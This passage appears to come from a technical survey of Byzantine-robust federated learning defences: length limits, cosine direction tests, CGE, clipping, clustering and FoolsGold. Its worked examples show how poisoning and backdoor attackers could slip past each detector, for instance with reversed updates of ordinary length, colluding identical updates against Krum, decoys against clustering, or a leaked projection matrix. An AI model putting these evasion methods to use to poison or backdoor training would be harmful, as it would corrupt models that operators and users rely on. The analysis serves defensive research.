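Xu and colleagues prove a related result about a known attack that takes the honest average and shifts each coordinate slightly. The false update can have a higher cosine to the average of all honest gradients than some honest updates do. They conclude that cosine similarity is unreliable against such attacks and base their detector, SignGuard, on the proportions of positive and negative coordinates instead. In one variant they added cosine similarity to an estimated reference. With ten Byzantine workers among 50, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the two versions accepted these shares of updates:

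| Attack | Honest, signs only | Honest, with cosine | Malicious, signs only | Malicious, with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradients | 69% | 76% | 39% | 10% |
| Slightly shifted average | 95% | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Cosine similarity helped a great deal against the reversal attack, which hardly changes the proportions of signs. It detected no additional Byzantine updates under the shifted-average attack, and the server discarded another 18% of the honest updates.

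Nguyen and colleagues point out that clustering based on comparisons between all pairs fails when the number of clusters is fixed and attackers insert at least as many different backdoors as there are clusters. One of the backdoored models is then likely to share a cluster with honest ones. FLAME therefore lets the number of clusters vary.

### How an inaccurate reference weakens a direction test

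Even a reference that no attacker has touched contains noise. Let c be its cosine similarity to the true gradient. An update that passes a zero-cosine threshold lies less than 90 degrees from the reference, but it may lie on the far side of the reference from the gradient, so the two angles add up. The lowest true cosine that can pass is just above

−√(1 − c²)

In the noise model, one honest update used as the reference lies 72 degrees from the gradient. An update can therefore pass at up to 162 degrees from the gradient, a true cosine of −0.95. Averaging clean updates with the same amount of noise improves the reference, as does computing one update on a batch that many times larger:

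| Clean updates averaged | Angle between reference and gradient | Lowest true cosine that can pass | Typical honest cosine to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72° | −0.95 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 43° | −0.69 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 17° | −0.29 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 5° | −0.09 | 0.31 |

A stricter threshold of at least √(1 − c²) rules out every backward update. When the reference is a single update, this minimum is 0.95, which would reject all the honest workers. With 100 updates it is 0.29, just below the typical honest score of 0.30. In this model, the minimum equals the typical honest score at 90 updates. With fewer, no threshold can both accept a typical honest update and exclude every backward one.

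An attacker has to know the noise in the reference to reach these worst cases. One who knows only g and sends −g gets a cosine of −0.32 to the one-update reference and fails the test. Secrecy can therefore protect a reference computed on private data, but not one taken from the previous aggregate. Averaging removes only random error, so if the server's clean data differ systematically from the workers' data, a larger sample does not bring the reference closer to the gradient of the workers' loss.

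### Measuring updates the server may not see

Updates can reveal private training data, so some systems hide them from the server. These systems usually split the information between two servers that are assumed not to share their parts. The detector must then compute L2 norms and cosine similarities without either server seeing an update.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, do this for a trusted reference s. Each worker adds a random mask r to its gradient g and sends g + r to the first server. The second server knows r but not g + r. For the inner product with the reference, each server computes its own part, and subtraction removes the mask:

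⟨g, s⟩ = ⟨g + r, s⟩ − ⟨r, s⟩

Length is harder, because its formula multiplies one server's secret by the other's:

‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2 · ⟨g + r, r⟩

The servers compute the last term with Paillier encryption, which allows them to add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. This takes a modular exponentiation for every coordinate. Qin and colleagues measured about 2.9 milliseconds per exponentiation, compared with 0.00005 milliseconds for an ordinary multiplication. According to their survey of related work, because this computation is so slow, some designers have dropped the length test and others let workers report their own lengths, which a Byzantine worker can falsify.

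They solve this by compressing the vector before encrypting it. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection multiplies a vector of d numbers by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector of k numbers. With high probability, the squared length changes by at most a fraction ε. They aim for ε = 0.2 with 99% confidence. For a model with 11.2 million weights, the compressed vector has about 1,120 numbers, or one for every 10,000 weights.

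The paper's bound on the cosine has its lower and upper ends swapped for positive values. The protocol compresses only the length and computes the inner product from complete vectors, so the measured cosine lies between 1/√(1 + ε) and 1/√(1 − ε) times the true one. A true value of 0.30 therefore comes out between 0.27 and 0.34. Compression never changes the sign, so it cannot affect a zero-cosine threshold.

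Compression made the computation 25 to 35 times faster and cut traffic between the servers by a factor of about 17. Accuracy stayed close to FLTrust's with up to 40% Byzantine workers. The timings assume a 512-bit encryption key, which is too short to be secure today, and longer keys would slow every encrypted operation. The second server learns the length and cosine of each worker's gradient, though not the gradient itself.

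Comparing every pair of models privately takes far more time and network traffic. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, split each model into two random-looking shares that add up to the original. The servers can add and subtract shares on their own but must exchange messages for every multiplication. One round of FLAME's filter with 32 workers and 11 million weights took 14,840 seconds (about four hours) and some 17,000 gigabytes of traffic.

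Zhang and colleagues project the models first, using a matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1, so the projection needs only additions and subtractions. The necessary size k depends on the number of workers and not on the size of the model:

k ≥ (4 + 2η′) / (ε² − ε³) · log n

The setting η′ controls the probability of a larger error. With η′ = 1 and ε = 0.1, k is 2,332 for 32 workers. The number of private multiplications falls from the order of n² · d to n² · log n, and the same round took 133 seconds and under four gigabytes. After filtering the models, the server aggregates the rest at full size. The reported robustness is almost the same as without projection.

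Their guarantee keeps the squared distance between each pair within 10% of its true value with about 99% probability, so around five of the 496 pairs could fall outside that range. The bound on the cosine is looser because both vectors and their inner product are subject to error. A true cosine of 0.1, typical of honest pairs in the noise model, could be measured as anything from 0 to 0.22, although the usual error is only about 1/√k, or 0.02. Zhang and colleagues also take cosines between full models. When those cosines all lie near 0.9998, a bound that permits any value above about 0.82 is too loose to be useful, and only the distance guarantee still helps.

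Both sets of guarantees assume that workers choose their updates without knowing the projection matrix. The matrix maps vectors to far fewer dimensions, so many long vectors project to zero. A Byzantine worker who knew the matrix could add one of these vectors to an honest update without changing its projected length. Qin and colleagues draw the matrix once, before training begins, so a leak would leave every later round open to this attack.

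## Testing the length of an update

A length test needs no reference vector. The server computes the L2 norm of each update and compares it with a limit. For n workers and d parameters, computing all the norms takes about n · d multiplications. The operator must choose the limit and decide what the server does with an update that exceeds it.

### Setting the limit

The simplest limit is a fixed bound M that the operator picks before training. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 on a task where 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. An operator can measure the lengths of honest updates in a trial run with trusted workers.

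A limit can also depend on the lengths of the current round's updates, for example 1.5 times their median. FLAME and SignGuard both derive their length limits from the median. As long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of honest lengths, but attackers can still move it within that range. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and all send very long updates, the overall median sits at the 62nd percentile of the honest lengths, and if two fifths do so, it sits at the 83rd.

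The server can also rank the updates by length. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) proposed norm filtering, in which the server drops the f longest updates and adds up the rest, where f is the largest number of Byzantine workers the operator expects. Later papers call this rule comparative gradient elimination, or CGE. The 2019 paper also describes norm-cap filtering, which keeps the f longest updates but shortens them to the length of the next longest.

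Suppose seven workers send updates of length 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.4, 6.1 and 20, and the operator sets f = 2. The update of length 20 is Byzantine, and so is the one of length 3.1, which points backwards. The update of length 6.1 comes from an honest worker that used a quarter as many examples as the others. In the noise model from earlier sections, the gradient has length 1 and the noise has length 3, so using a quarter as many examples doubles the noise to length 6. The table gives the lengths of these three updates after the server applies the rule.

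| Rule | Byzantine, 20 | Honest, 6.1 | Byzantine, 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop above a fixed bound of 10 | out | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Drop above 1.5 times the median | out | out | 3.1 |
| Drop the two longest (CGE) | out | out | 3.1 |
| Cap the two longest (norm-cap filtering) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Normalise to the median | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Both ranking rules depend on a correct f. If three of the seven workers send false updates of length 1,000 while f is 2, CGE drops two and adds the third to the sum. Norm-cap filtering does even worse, because the third-longest update, which sets the cap, is also false, so all three keep their full length. A limit based on the median would still catch them. Setting f too high is safer but discards honest updates, since CGE drops f updates in every round, even when all the workers are honest.

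### Whether to drop, clip or normalise

Dropping an update makes sense when no honest worker could produce one of that length, for example when a numerical overflow caused it. Dropping offers little extra protection against an attacker who knows the limit and stays just below it. Sun and colleagues therefore treat dropping and clipping as equivalent against a strong attacker, and they study clipping.

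The choice between dropping and clipping an update matters more when the worker is honest. Dropping the update of length 6.1 loses that worker's entire contribution to the round. Clipping it to 4.8, which is 1.5 times the median, keeps its direction and 79% of its length. Clipping is therefore the better default when a long update could be honest.

Normalising also lengthens short updates. In the noise model, this improves the average, because honest updates differ in length only through their noise. A worker with four times the usual number of examples sends an update of length 1.8, and normalising it to 3.2 gives this less noisy gradient more weight. With non-IID data, however, an update may be short because the model already fits that worker's data, in which case normalising amplifies what is mostly noise.

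Gupta and Vaidya suggest a normalising version of norm-cap filtering. They argue informally, without a proof, that it might tolerate more attackers because it would lengthen honest gradients while keeping the same limit on Byzantine ones.

### Why CGE can reach the right model

CGE drops the f longest updates, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. If it keeps a Byzantine update, then at least one of the dropped updates was honest and at least as long. Any Byzantine update it keeps is therefore no longer than some honest one, though CGE does not try to identify the Byzantine workers.

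This is enough only if honest gradients become short near the right model. Gupta and Vaidya therefore assume redundancy, meaning that the honest workers' losses all reach their minimum at the same weights w\*. In their main example, linear regression without measurement error, each worker holds some equations about the unknown weights, and any n − 2f honest workers together hold enough to determine w\*. The server can then drop f honest workers without changing the answer.

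The proof also assumes that each honest gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move, and that the average loss of any n − 2f honest workers curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. Let r be the distance from the current weights to w\*. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Each honest gradient is zero at w\*, so its length at distance r is at most L · r.
2. Each surviving false update is no longer than some honest gradient, so the f attackers together push the model away from w\* with a force of at most f · L · r.
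3. At least n − 2f honest gradients survive, and together they pull the model towards w\* with a force of at least (n − 2f) · γ · r.
4. The pull exceeds the push when (n − 2f) · γ > f · L, which is the same as

f/n < 1 / (2 + L/γ)

Both forces shrink in proportion to r, so the attackers cannot keep the model at a fixed distance from w\*. With suitably decreasing learning rates, the model converges exactly to w\*. The result also holds when honest workers report late, provided the delay is bounded and the server uses their last gradients in the meantime.

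For norm-cap filtering, Gupta and Vaidya state the weaker condition f/n < 1/(2 + L/γ − γ/L). They leave its proof to a later revision of the manuscript. The largest tolerable Byzantine share under each condition depends on the ratio L/γ:

| L/γ | CGE | Norm-cap filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.4% |

A ratio of 1 describes a perfectly round bowl. In a long, narrow valley, the ratio is high, both rules tolerate few attackers, and capping has almost no advantage over dropping.

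*Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning using D-SGD and Norm-Based Comparative Gradient Elimination* (Gupta, Liu and Vaidya, 2020) extends the CGE result to mini-batch gradients with IID data. The condition on f/n has the same form, but the paper guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the minimum. For a quadratic loss with equal curvature in every direction (L = γ = 1), 40 workers and eight attackers, its formula bounds the expected squared distance from the minimum by about 18σ² at the best learning rate, where σ² is the bound on the noise variance. At that distance, the gradient is about four times as long as the noise. The guarantee therefore covers only an early stage of training, well before the noise is three times as long as the gradient, as in the noise model.

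Real workers rarely have losses with exactly the same minimum. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, relax the assumption by allowing the minimum to move by up to ε when the server leaves out some of the workers. More precisely, they compare any n − f workers with any subset that contains at least n − 2f of them. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε in general, and that an impractically slow algorithm can guarantee 2ε. For CGE, the guaranteed error is

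(4 · f · L) / (α · γ) · ε, where α = 1 − (f/n) · (1 + 2L/γ)

and α must be positive. In this formula, γ describes the average loss of n − f honest workers. For ten workers, one attacker and L/γ = 2, the error can be up to 16ε. The condition on α again keeps the Byzantine share below a third.

### What the CGE experiments tested

Gupta and Vaidya tested CGE on a regression problem with two unknown weights and six workers, one of them Byzantine. The attacker knew w\* and sent a vector that pointed away from it and was just short enough to pass the filter. CGE still converged to w\*, whichever worker was Byzantine. The Byzantine share of 16.7% was just below the theoretical limit of 17.0%.

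Liu and colleagues added measurement noise to the same kind of problem, which gave ε = 0.089. They compared CGE with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The table gives the final distance from the honest workers' minimum.

| Byzantine behaviour | CGE | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses its own gradient | 0.024 | 0.017 |
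| Sends very long random vectors | 0.00005 | 0.0015 |

All four errors are below ε, although the Byzantine share of 16.7% slightly exceeds the 15.1% that the theorem for CGE allows with these data. CGE does best against the random vectors because they are usually the longest updates, and dropping them leaves exactly the sum of the honest updates.

In larger tests, Gupta and colleagues used 40 workers, eight of them faulty, to train a neural network with 431,080 weights to recognise handwritten digits. The network's loss does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The faulty workers either reversed their gradients or trained on wrong labels. CGE performed about as well as the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the averaging version of Krum, and it was faster. With wrong labels, an iteration took 0.57 seconds with CGE, 0.90 with the trimmed mean, 2.23 with the averaging version of Krum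 and 2.47 with the geometric median. Liu and colleagues ran similar tests on digits and pictures of clothing with ten workers, three of them faulty, and the final losses were close to those without faults.

These faults are fairly mild. A worker that reverses its own noisy gradient mostly sends reversed noise, which cancels out over many workers. In the noise model, with eight such workers among 40, the plain average has a component of (32 − 8)/40 = 0.6 along the true gradient, down from 1. Training would slow down but continue even without a defence.

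Gupta and colleagues also designed a fault against CGE. Each faulty worker reversed its gradient and scaled it to the (f + 1)-th largest honest length, so the server kept the false updates and dropped honest ones. With ten such workers, plain CGE converged slowly. The noise model gives a component of about (20 − 10)/30 = 0.33 in this case, which fits the slowdown.

Two changes helped, and both reduce noise. One was a larger batch, and the other was an exponential average of each worker's gradients over time, which the server computes as

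hᵢ(new) = β · hᵢ(old) + (1 − β) · uᵢ

The server then applies CGE to the averages hᵢ. This raised the time per iteration from 0.61 to 0.73 seconds. If the gradient changes slowly, β = 0.6 halves the length of the noise, as would quadrupling the batch size.

### Clipping against backdoors

An attacker who wants to insert a backdoor in a single round has to send a long update. If 30 workers hold equal amounts of data, the attacker must multiply the intended change by 30 to offset the averaging, so a length limit of M restricts that change to M/30 per round.

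Sun and colleagues tested this defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 workers per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest workers could also hold correctly labelled 7s from those writers, which could partly undo the damage. The attacker knew the limit, M, so it trained its backdoored model to stay within M/30 of the current model, then scaled up the difference.

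With one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise to the aggregate weakened the attack further. The backdoor was also less successful when attackers made up less than 1% of the population. Sun and colleagues caution that their attack may not be the strongest possible under a length limit, especially for an attacker who can plan over several rounds.

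Norm bounding was less effective on other data. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on digits, where the undefended model followed the backdoor on about 88% of the attacker's inputs after 300 rounds. A norm bound of 5 with added noise reduced this to 16%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still had success rates of 60% to 70% under a bound of 10. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, the backdoor's success rate was 43% under a bound of 15, or 35% with added noise.

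A tighter bound might have been more effective, but it can also make the model less accurate. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had already tested clipping with added noise on word prediction. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, and with looser settings the attack worked if the attacker controlled 5% of the workers in a single round. Unlike in Sun and colleagues' test, the honest workers had no correct examples of the backdoored inputs. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded to Sun and colleagues' paper by arguing that federated learning can be backdoored.

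Clipping therefore makes backdoors slower and harder to insert, but it does not reliably prevent them. These experiments all date from 2018 to 2020 and used models far smaller than Covenant-72B, so they are of little help in choosing a bound for a large language model.

### Reversed updates of ordinary length

A length test doesn't check an update's direction. In the noise model, an honest update has length 3.16 but contributes only 1 along the true gradient, because the rest is noise. An attacker who knows the gradient can send an update of the same length in the opposite direction, contributing −3.16 and canceling about three honest workers.

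With 50 workers, of whom ten are Byzantine, the component of the average along the gradient is

(40 × 1 − 10 × 3.16) / 50 ≈ 0.17

instead of 1. Twelve attackers reduce it to almost zero, and 13 reverse it. At a learning rate of 1/L, ten attackers cut the guaranteed fall in the loss from 0.41/L to 0.08/L, even though every update has an ordinary length.

CGE makes this worse because the server drops only honest updates if the attackers shorten theirs very slightly. The table assumes that f equals the true number of attackers.

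| Byzantine workers out of 50 | Plain average | CGE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| 13 | −0.08 | −0.46 |

Norm-cap filtering and clipping to the median give nearly the same values as the plain average, because they keep the honest updates. CGE fails once f/n exceeds 1/(2 + 3.16), or 19%. This is the theorem's condition with L/γ replaced by 3.16, the ratio of an honest update's length to its useful part.

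The attackers don't need to see the honest updates. Ten colluding workers can compute honest gradients on their own data and average them to get a vector whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.73. If they all send the negative of this vector, scaled to length 3.16, they still reduce the mean update's component along the true gradient to 0.34.

Reducing the noise weakens the attack because it shortens the honest updates, so attackers must also send shorter updates to go unnoticed. Exponential averaging with β = 0.6 lowers the typical length of an honest update to 1.8. With ten attackers, the plain average then has a component of 0.44 along the true gradient, and it takes 18 attackers to reverse that component.

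### Short reversed updates and inner product manipulation

Attackers can also send reversed updates that are much shorter than honest ones. Xie and colleagues use the term "inner product manipulation" for any attack that tries to make the inner product of the aggregate and the true gradient negative. They argue that a robust rule should keep this product nonnegative in expectation, and that a bound on the aggregate's distance from the true gradient, such as Krum's, does not ensure this.

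A typical version of the attack multiplies an estimate of the gradient by a negative number, such as the −0.1 used in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*. Such an update stays under every upper limit on length, but it does little harm to an average. With ten attackers among 50 workers, the aggregate's component along the gradient is still 0.78 under plain averaging and 0.73 under CGE.

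The danger is greater when the server selects one update as the whole aggregate, as Krum does. Xie and colleagues prove that Krum can select a short reversed update when the number of Byzantine workers is the largest the rule permits, n = 2f + 3. The proof assumes that all attackers send −ε times the average v of the honest gradients and that each honest gradient lies within ‖v‖ of v. It compares two scores:

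- Krum counts each update's f + 1 nearest neighbours. For an attacker, f − 1 of these are the identical updates of its partners, at distance zero. Only two honest neighbours add to its score, and each lies at most (2 + ε) · ‖v‖ away. The score is at most 2 · (2 + ε)² · ‖v‖².
- An honest update has no identical copies. If ε is small enough compared with the gaps between honest updates, each of its f + 1 neighbours is at least ε · ‖v‖ away, so its score is at least (f + 1) · ε² · ‖v‖².

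An honest update's score grows with the number of workers, but the attackers' doesn't. For ε = 1, the proof guarantees that Krum selects a false update once there are more than 20 honest workers. In practice, Xie and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded with only 14 honest workers.

Xie and colleagues give an example of an attack on a coordinate-wise median in which three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, while the honest average is 0.1. The attackers' values only need to be lower than every honest one, and in many dimensions this tends to make the whole vector long. An upper limit on length can therefore help protect a median, but it does not protect Krum.

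A lower limit, such as a third of the median length, would catch the update −0.1g, where g is the true gradient. Attackers can avoid this by adding random noise until the update has an ordinary length. This moves a lone attacker's update further from the honest ones, so Krum is no longer likely to select it. But colluders can all add the same noise, which keeps their updates identical. Under the noise model, with 25 workers, 11 of them attackers, each attacker has a Krum score of about 40, compared with 216 for an honest worker.

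Normalising makes short reversed updates more dangerous. It scales −0.1g up to the ordinary length of 3.16, and ten such updates then reduce the average's component along g to 0.17. A server that normalises updates therefore also needs to test their direction.

### False alarms and outdated bounds

Honest updates can be long for harmless reasons, such as extra local training. If the gradient stays roughly constant and the noise is independent from step to step, the sum of E local gradients in the noise model has length √(E² + 9E), which is 8.4 for five steps and 13.8 for ten. If most workers take five steps and the limit is 1.5 times the median length, a ten-step update exceeds it. Yet the ten-step update is better aligned with the gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.73 compared with 0.60 for the five-step updates.

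Dividing each update by the number of steps removes this false alarm, but the server usually has to rely on the worker to report that number. A Byzantine worker could claim a thousand steps to make a long update look short. The false claim doesn't help the worker if the server also uses the divided updates in the aggregate.

Small batches make updates longer by adding noise, and unusual data make them longer because the model does not yet fit those data well. Unusual data are the more serious problem because the same workers may exceed the limit in every round. If two honest workers out of ten hold examples in a dialect that the model handles badly, CGE with f = 2 can drop both workers' updates every round, so that the model never learns the dialect. The theory behind CGE excludes this case by assuming redundancy, which means that the other workers' data would lead to the same model.

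The lengths of honest updates also change during training. Gupta and Vaidya point out that a constant threshold must be chosen carefully in advance, whereas CGE compares the lengths within each round. Suppose the gradient has length 30 at the start and 0.1 near the end, with noise of length 3 throughout. Honest updates shrink from about 30 to 3. A fixed bound of 45 is sensible at first, but near the end it permits updates 15 times the ordinary length. One attacker among 50 workers can then change the average update's component along the gradient from 0.1 to −0.8. If the operator sets the bound at 4.5 to suit the end of training, a server that drops long updates rejects every honest update at the start.

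A limit of 1.5 times the median length falls automatically from 45 to 4.5 as the median falls from 30 to 3. With this limit, a single attacker can no longer reverse the average near the end of training. Two attackers still can, because noise keeps the honest updates, and therefore the limit, from shrinking as far as the gradient does.

### Signs in the logs

An operator can recognise some of these problems by recording the length of every update, the length of the aggregate and which workers were rejected.

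| Problem | Pattern in the logs |
|---|---|
| Value of f too low | The longest accepted update is many times the median length |
| Reversed updates of ordinary length | Individual lengths stay the same, but the aggregate suddenly becomes shorter |
| Short reversed updates | Several workers send unusually short or identical updates, and Krum keeps selecting them |
| Honest workers with unusual data | The same workers exceed the limit in most rounds |
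| More local steps or smaller batches | Rejections follow the workers' step counts or batch sizes |
| Outdated fixed bound | The median length falls, and rejections or clipping stop almost entirely |

An attack can shorten the aggregate, but so can convergence. In the noise model with 50 honest workers, the average is 0.34 times as long as a single update. Ten reversed updates lower this ratio to 0.13. Without an attack, the ratio is 0.14 once training has converged and only noise remains. To tell the two cases apart, the operator can check whether the loss on separate test data has stopped falling too early, which requires some idea of how low the loss should go.

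## Testing the direction of an update

A direction test can catch reversed updates that a length test accepts because their length is ordinary. The server computes the cosine similarity between each update and a reference, or between each pair of updates. The operator has to decide which values count as suspicious.

### From a cosine to a decision

The simplest rule rejects every update whose cosine similarity to the reference is negative, meaning the angle between the two vectors is more than 90 degrees. A stricter rule rejects every update whose cosine is below a chosen positive value. The server can also weight each update by its cosine and give zero weight to updates with a negative cosine, as FLTrust does.

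*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) allows the threshold to be either a fixed number in a public policy or the mean cosine of the current round. Its protocol works on hidden updates, and nobody, including the workers, can find out whose update the server rejected.

The table applies these rules to eight workers. Five of them send ordinary honest updates, whose cosines to the reference are 0.42, 0.35, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.22, and all the rules keep these updates. The other three workers are harder to judge.

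| Rule | Honest, unusual data (0.05) | Byzantine, reversed (−0.30) | Byzantine, long and mostly sideways (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject obtuse angles | kept | out | kept |
| Reject below 0.15 | out | out | out |
| Reject below the mean (0.18) | out | out | out |
| Weight by cosine | weight 0.05 | weight 0 | weight 0.10 |

Weighting has an advantage when honest updates differ only in noise. In the noise model from earlier sections, where the gradient has length 1 and the noise has length 3, an update computed from a larger batch is more accurate and has a higher cosine to the gradient, so it gets more weight.

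### Deriving a threshold from honest cosines

A threshold makes sense only in relation to the cosines that honest workers produce. If their noise is independent, an honest update's expected cosine to the reference is

√ρ · c

where ρ is the typical cosine between two honest updates and c is the cosine between the reference and the true gradient. An operator can measure ρ in a trial run with trusted workers. In the noise model, ρ is 0.1 and an average of 100 clean updates has c = 0.96, so the expected cosine is 0.30.

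The threshold has to lie below this value by a margin that depends on how much the cosines of honest updates vary. If noise is spread evenly over D directions, their standard deviation is roughly 1/√D. Real noise is not spread evenly over all the weights, so the table assumes only 100 directions. It shows the share of honest updates that each threshold rejects. The last column assumes a gradient one tenth as long, with the same noise.

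| Threshold | Reference from 100 clean updates | Reference from one clean update | 100 clean updates, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 15% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 50% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 85% | 97% |

Rejecting updates with obtuse angles therefore causes almost no false alarms in one case but rejects about half of the honest updates in another. An operator who can run a trial can set the threshold without the model, for example at the fifth percentile of the cosines measured for honest updates. The trial has to cover late rounds as well as early ones.

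A threshold at the mean cosine similarity adapts by itself, but it rejects about half of the honest workers when nobody attacks. Attackers can also move it. If ten of 50 workers are Byzantine and send updates with a cosine of 0.6 to a good reference, the mean rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The server then rejects almost three quarters of the honest workers and accepts about 11 of them along with all ten attackers.

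*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* suggests an inter-means algorithm as a more accurate but computationally heavier alternative. Such algorithms usually split the scores into two groups, move the threshold to the midpoint between the group averages, and repeat until the threshold stops changing. For the eight workers above, this lowers the threshold from 0.18 to 0.13 but still excludes the honest worker with unusual data.

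### Keeping the largest group

Clustering compares the updates with one another and so needs no reference vector. The version in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* works as follows:

1. The server computes the cosine between every pair of updates and treats each update as a group of its own.
2. It merges the two groups with the highest average cosine between their members, and repeats this until two groups remain.
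3. It averages the updates in the larger group and discards the smaller one.

Suppose there are eight honest workers and two attackers, and both attackers send −g, where g is the true gradient. The attackers' updates have a cosine similarity of 1, so they merge first. The honest workers' updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one another and −0.32 with the attackers' updates, and they end up in the other group.

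However, the server always forms two groups, which attackers can exploit. One attacker sends −g as a decoy. Another sends a very long vector that is almost perpendicular to all the other updates but leans slightly towards the honest ones. The long vector matches the honest group most closely, so the server leaves the decoy alone in the other group and includes the long vector in the average.

This rule fails when updates are long, as the earlier CIFAR-10 results showed, and even simple attacks can produce long updates. The table gives more accuracies from the same tests, in which five of the 20 workers were Byzantine. The clipped version shortens updates to the median length of all updates received so far.

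| Data and attack | Plain average | Clustering | Clustering with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID, random noise | 10.0% | 10.0% | 78.8% |
| IID, every local step reversed | 10.0% | 10.0% | 78.0% |
| IID, wrong labels | 69.5% | 75.6% | 63.1% |
| Non-IID, no attack | 63.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Non-IID, random noise | 10.0% | 10.0% | 48.6% |
| Non-IID, every local step reversed | 10.0% | 10.2% | 24.3% |

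Discarding a group in every round does little harm when nobody attacks. With non-IID data, though, clipping repairs only part of the damage, and with wrong labels on IID data, clipping makes the result worse. Clipping does not change any cosine, so the server would divide a given set of updates the same way with or without it. The worse result with wrong labels must come from the changed lengths and their effect on later rounds.

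### Too unlike or too alike

The rules so far penalize updates that differ too much from the reference or the other updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, which instead penalizes workers whose updates are too similar. It targets Sybils, multiple identities controlled by one attacker. Sybils serve the same goal, so their updates keep pushing the model in the same direction, whereas honest workers with different data push it in different directions.

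In one experiment, ten honest workers each held the images of one handwritten digit, and each Sybil held 1s labelled as 7s. The model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two, because the two Sybils outnumbered the only honest worker with 1s.

FoolsGold assigns each worker a weight between 0 and 1 in five steps:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each worker has sent so far. Sums reveal a shared goal better than single updates, in which noise can hide it.
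2. It computes the cosine between every pair of sums, using the output-layer weights that matter most to the model's predictions. Worker i's highest cosine to any other worker is vᵢ.
3. If worker j has a higher maximum than worker i, the server multiplies i's cosine to j by vᵢ/vⱼ. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, and it protects honest workers who happen to resemble a Sybil.
4. Each worker's score is one minus its highest remaining cosine. The server divides all the scores by the largest, so at least one worker scores 1.
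5. It turns each score α into the weight κ · (ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, where κ is a setting that is usually 1. The server adds up the weighted updates.

Suppose two Sybils have a cosine of 0.95 to each other, honest worker A has a cosine of 0.7 to both, and honest worker B has a cosine of 0.05 to everyone else. The Sybils score 0.05 and get zero weight, while B gets full weight. Pardoning lowers A's cosine from 0.7 to 0.52, which gives A a weight of 0.44. Without pardoning, A's weight would be zero.

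FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers and no honest majority. In the most extreme test, 990 Sybils joined ten honest workers, and it still prevented the attack. A rule that keeps the largest cluster would have kept the Sybils. Fung and colleagues gave Krum's averaging variant the true number of attackers, but it failed once more than a third of the workers were Sybils.

FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates have no other attacker's updates to resemble. When a single worker tried to insert a backdoor that made the model classify marked images as 7s, the backdoor failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the server had penalised an honest worker and the model rarely recognised 7s. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) found that, in models that classify graphs, FoolsGold raised the success rate of a single attacker's backdoor and lowered ordinary accuracy,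 probably because the attacker received more weight than the honest workers.

IID data also make honest workers' summed updates similar. In the noise model, if the gradient stays constant, the sums of two honest workers' updates over T rounds have a cosine of T/(T + 9), which is 0.53 after ten rounds and 0.92 after 100. With κ = 1 and a maximally dissimilar worker present, a worker starts to lose weight when its highest cosine with any other worker exceeds 0.38, and it gets zero weight above 0.62. Honest workers would therefore lose all influence after about 15 rounds.

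If nobody attacks and all honest workers are equally similar to one another, the division in the fourth step restores everyone's weight, but small differences in similarity can reduce some honest workers' weights to zero. In an example with four honest workers, the first two have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other, the third has 0.90 with both of them, and the fourth has 0.85 with all three. Their scores after pardoning are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20, which give weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If an attacker joins with a vector perpendicular to all of theirs, it scores 1, all four honest weights fall to zero, and the attacker alone determines the gradient step.

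Fung and colleagues tested shared data by varying the overlap between workers' data from none to complete, with ten honest workers and five Sybils. In every combination, fewer than 1% of the attacks' target images were misclassified as the attackers intended. They observed that mini-batch noise still made honest workers' updates differ from one another, while the Sybils' wrong labels gave their updates a distinct common pattern. The experiment measured the attack's success, so it provides little evidence about how much weight honest workers lost.

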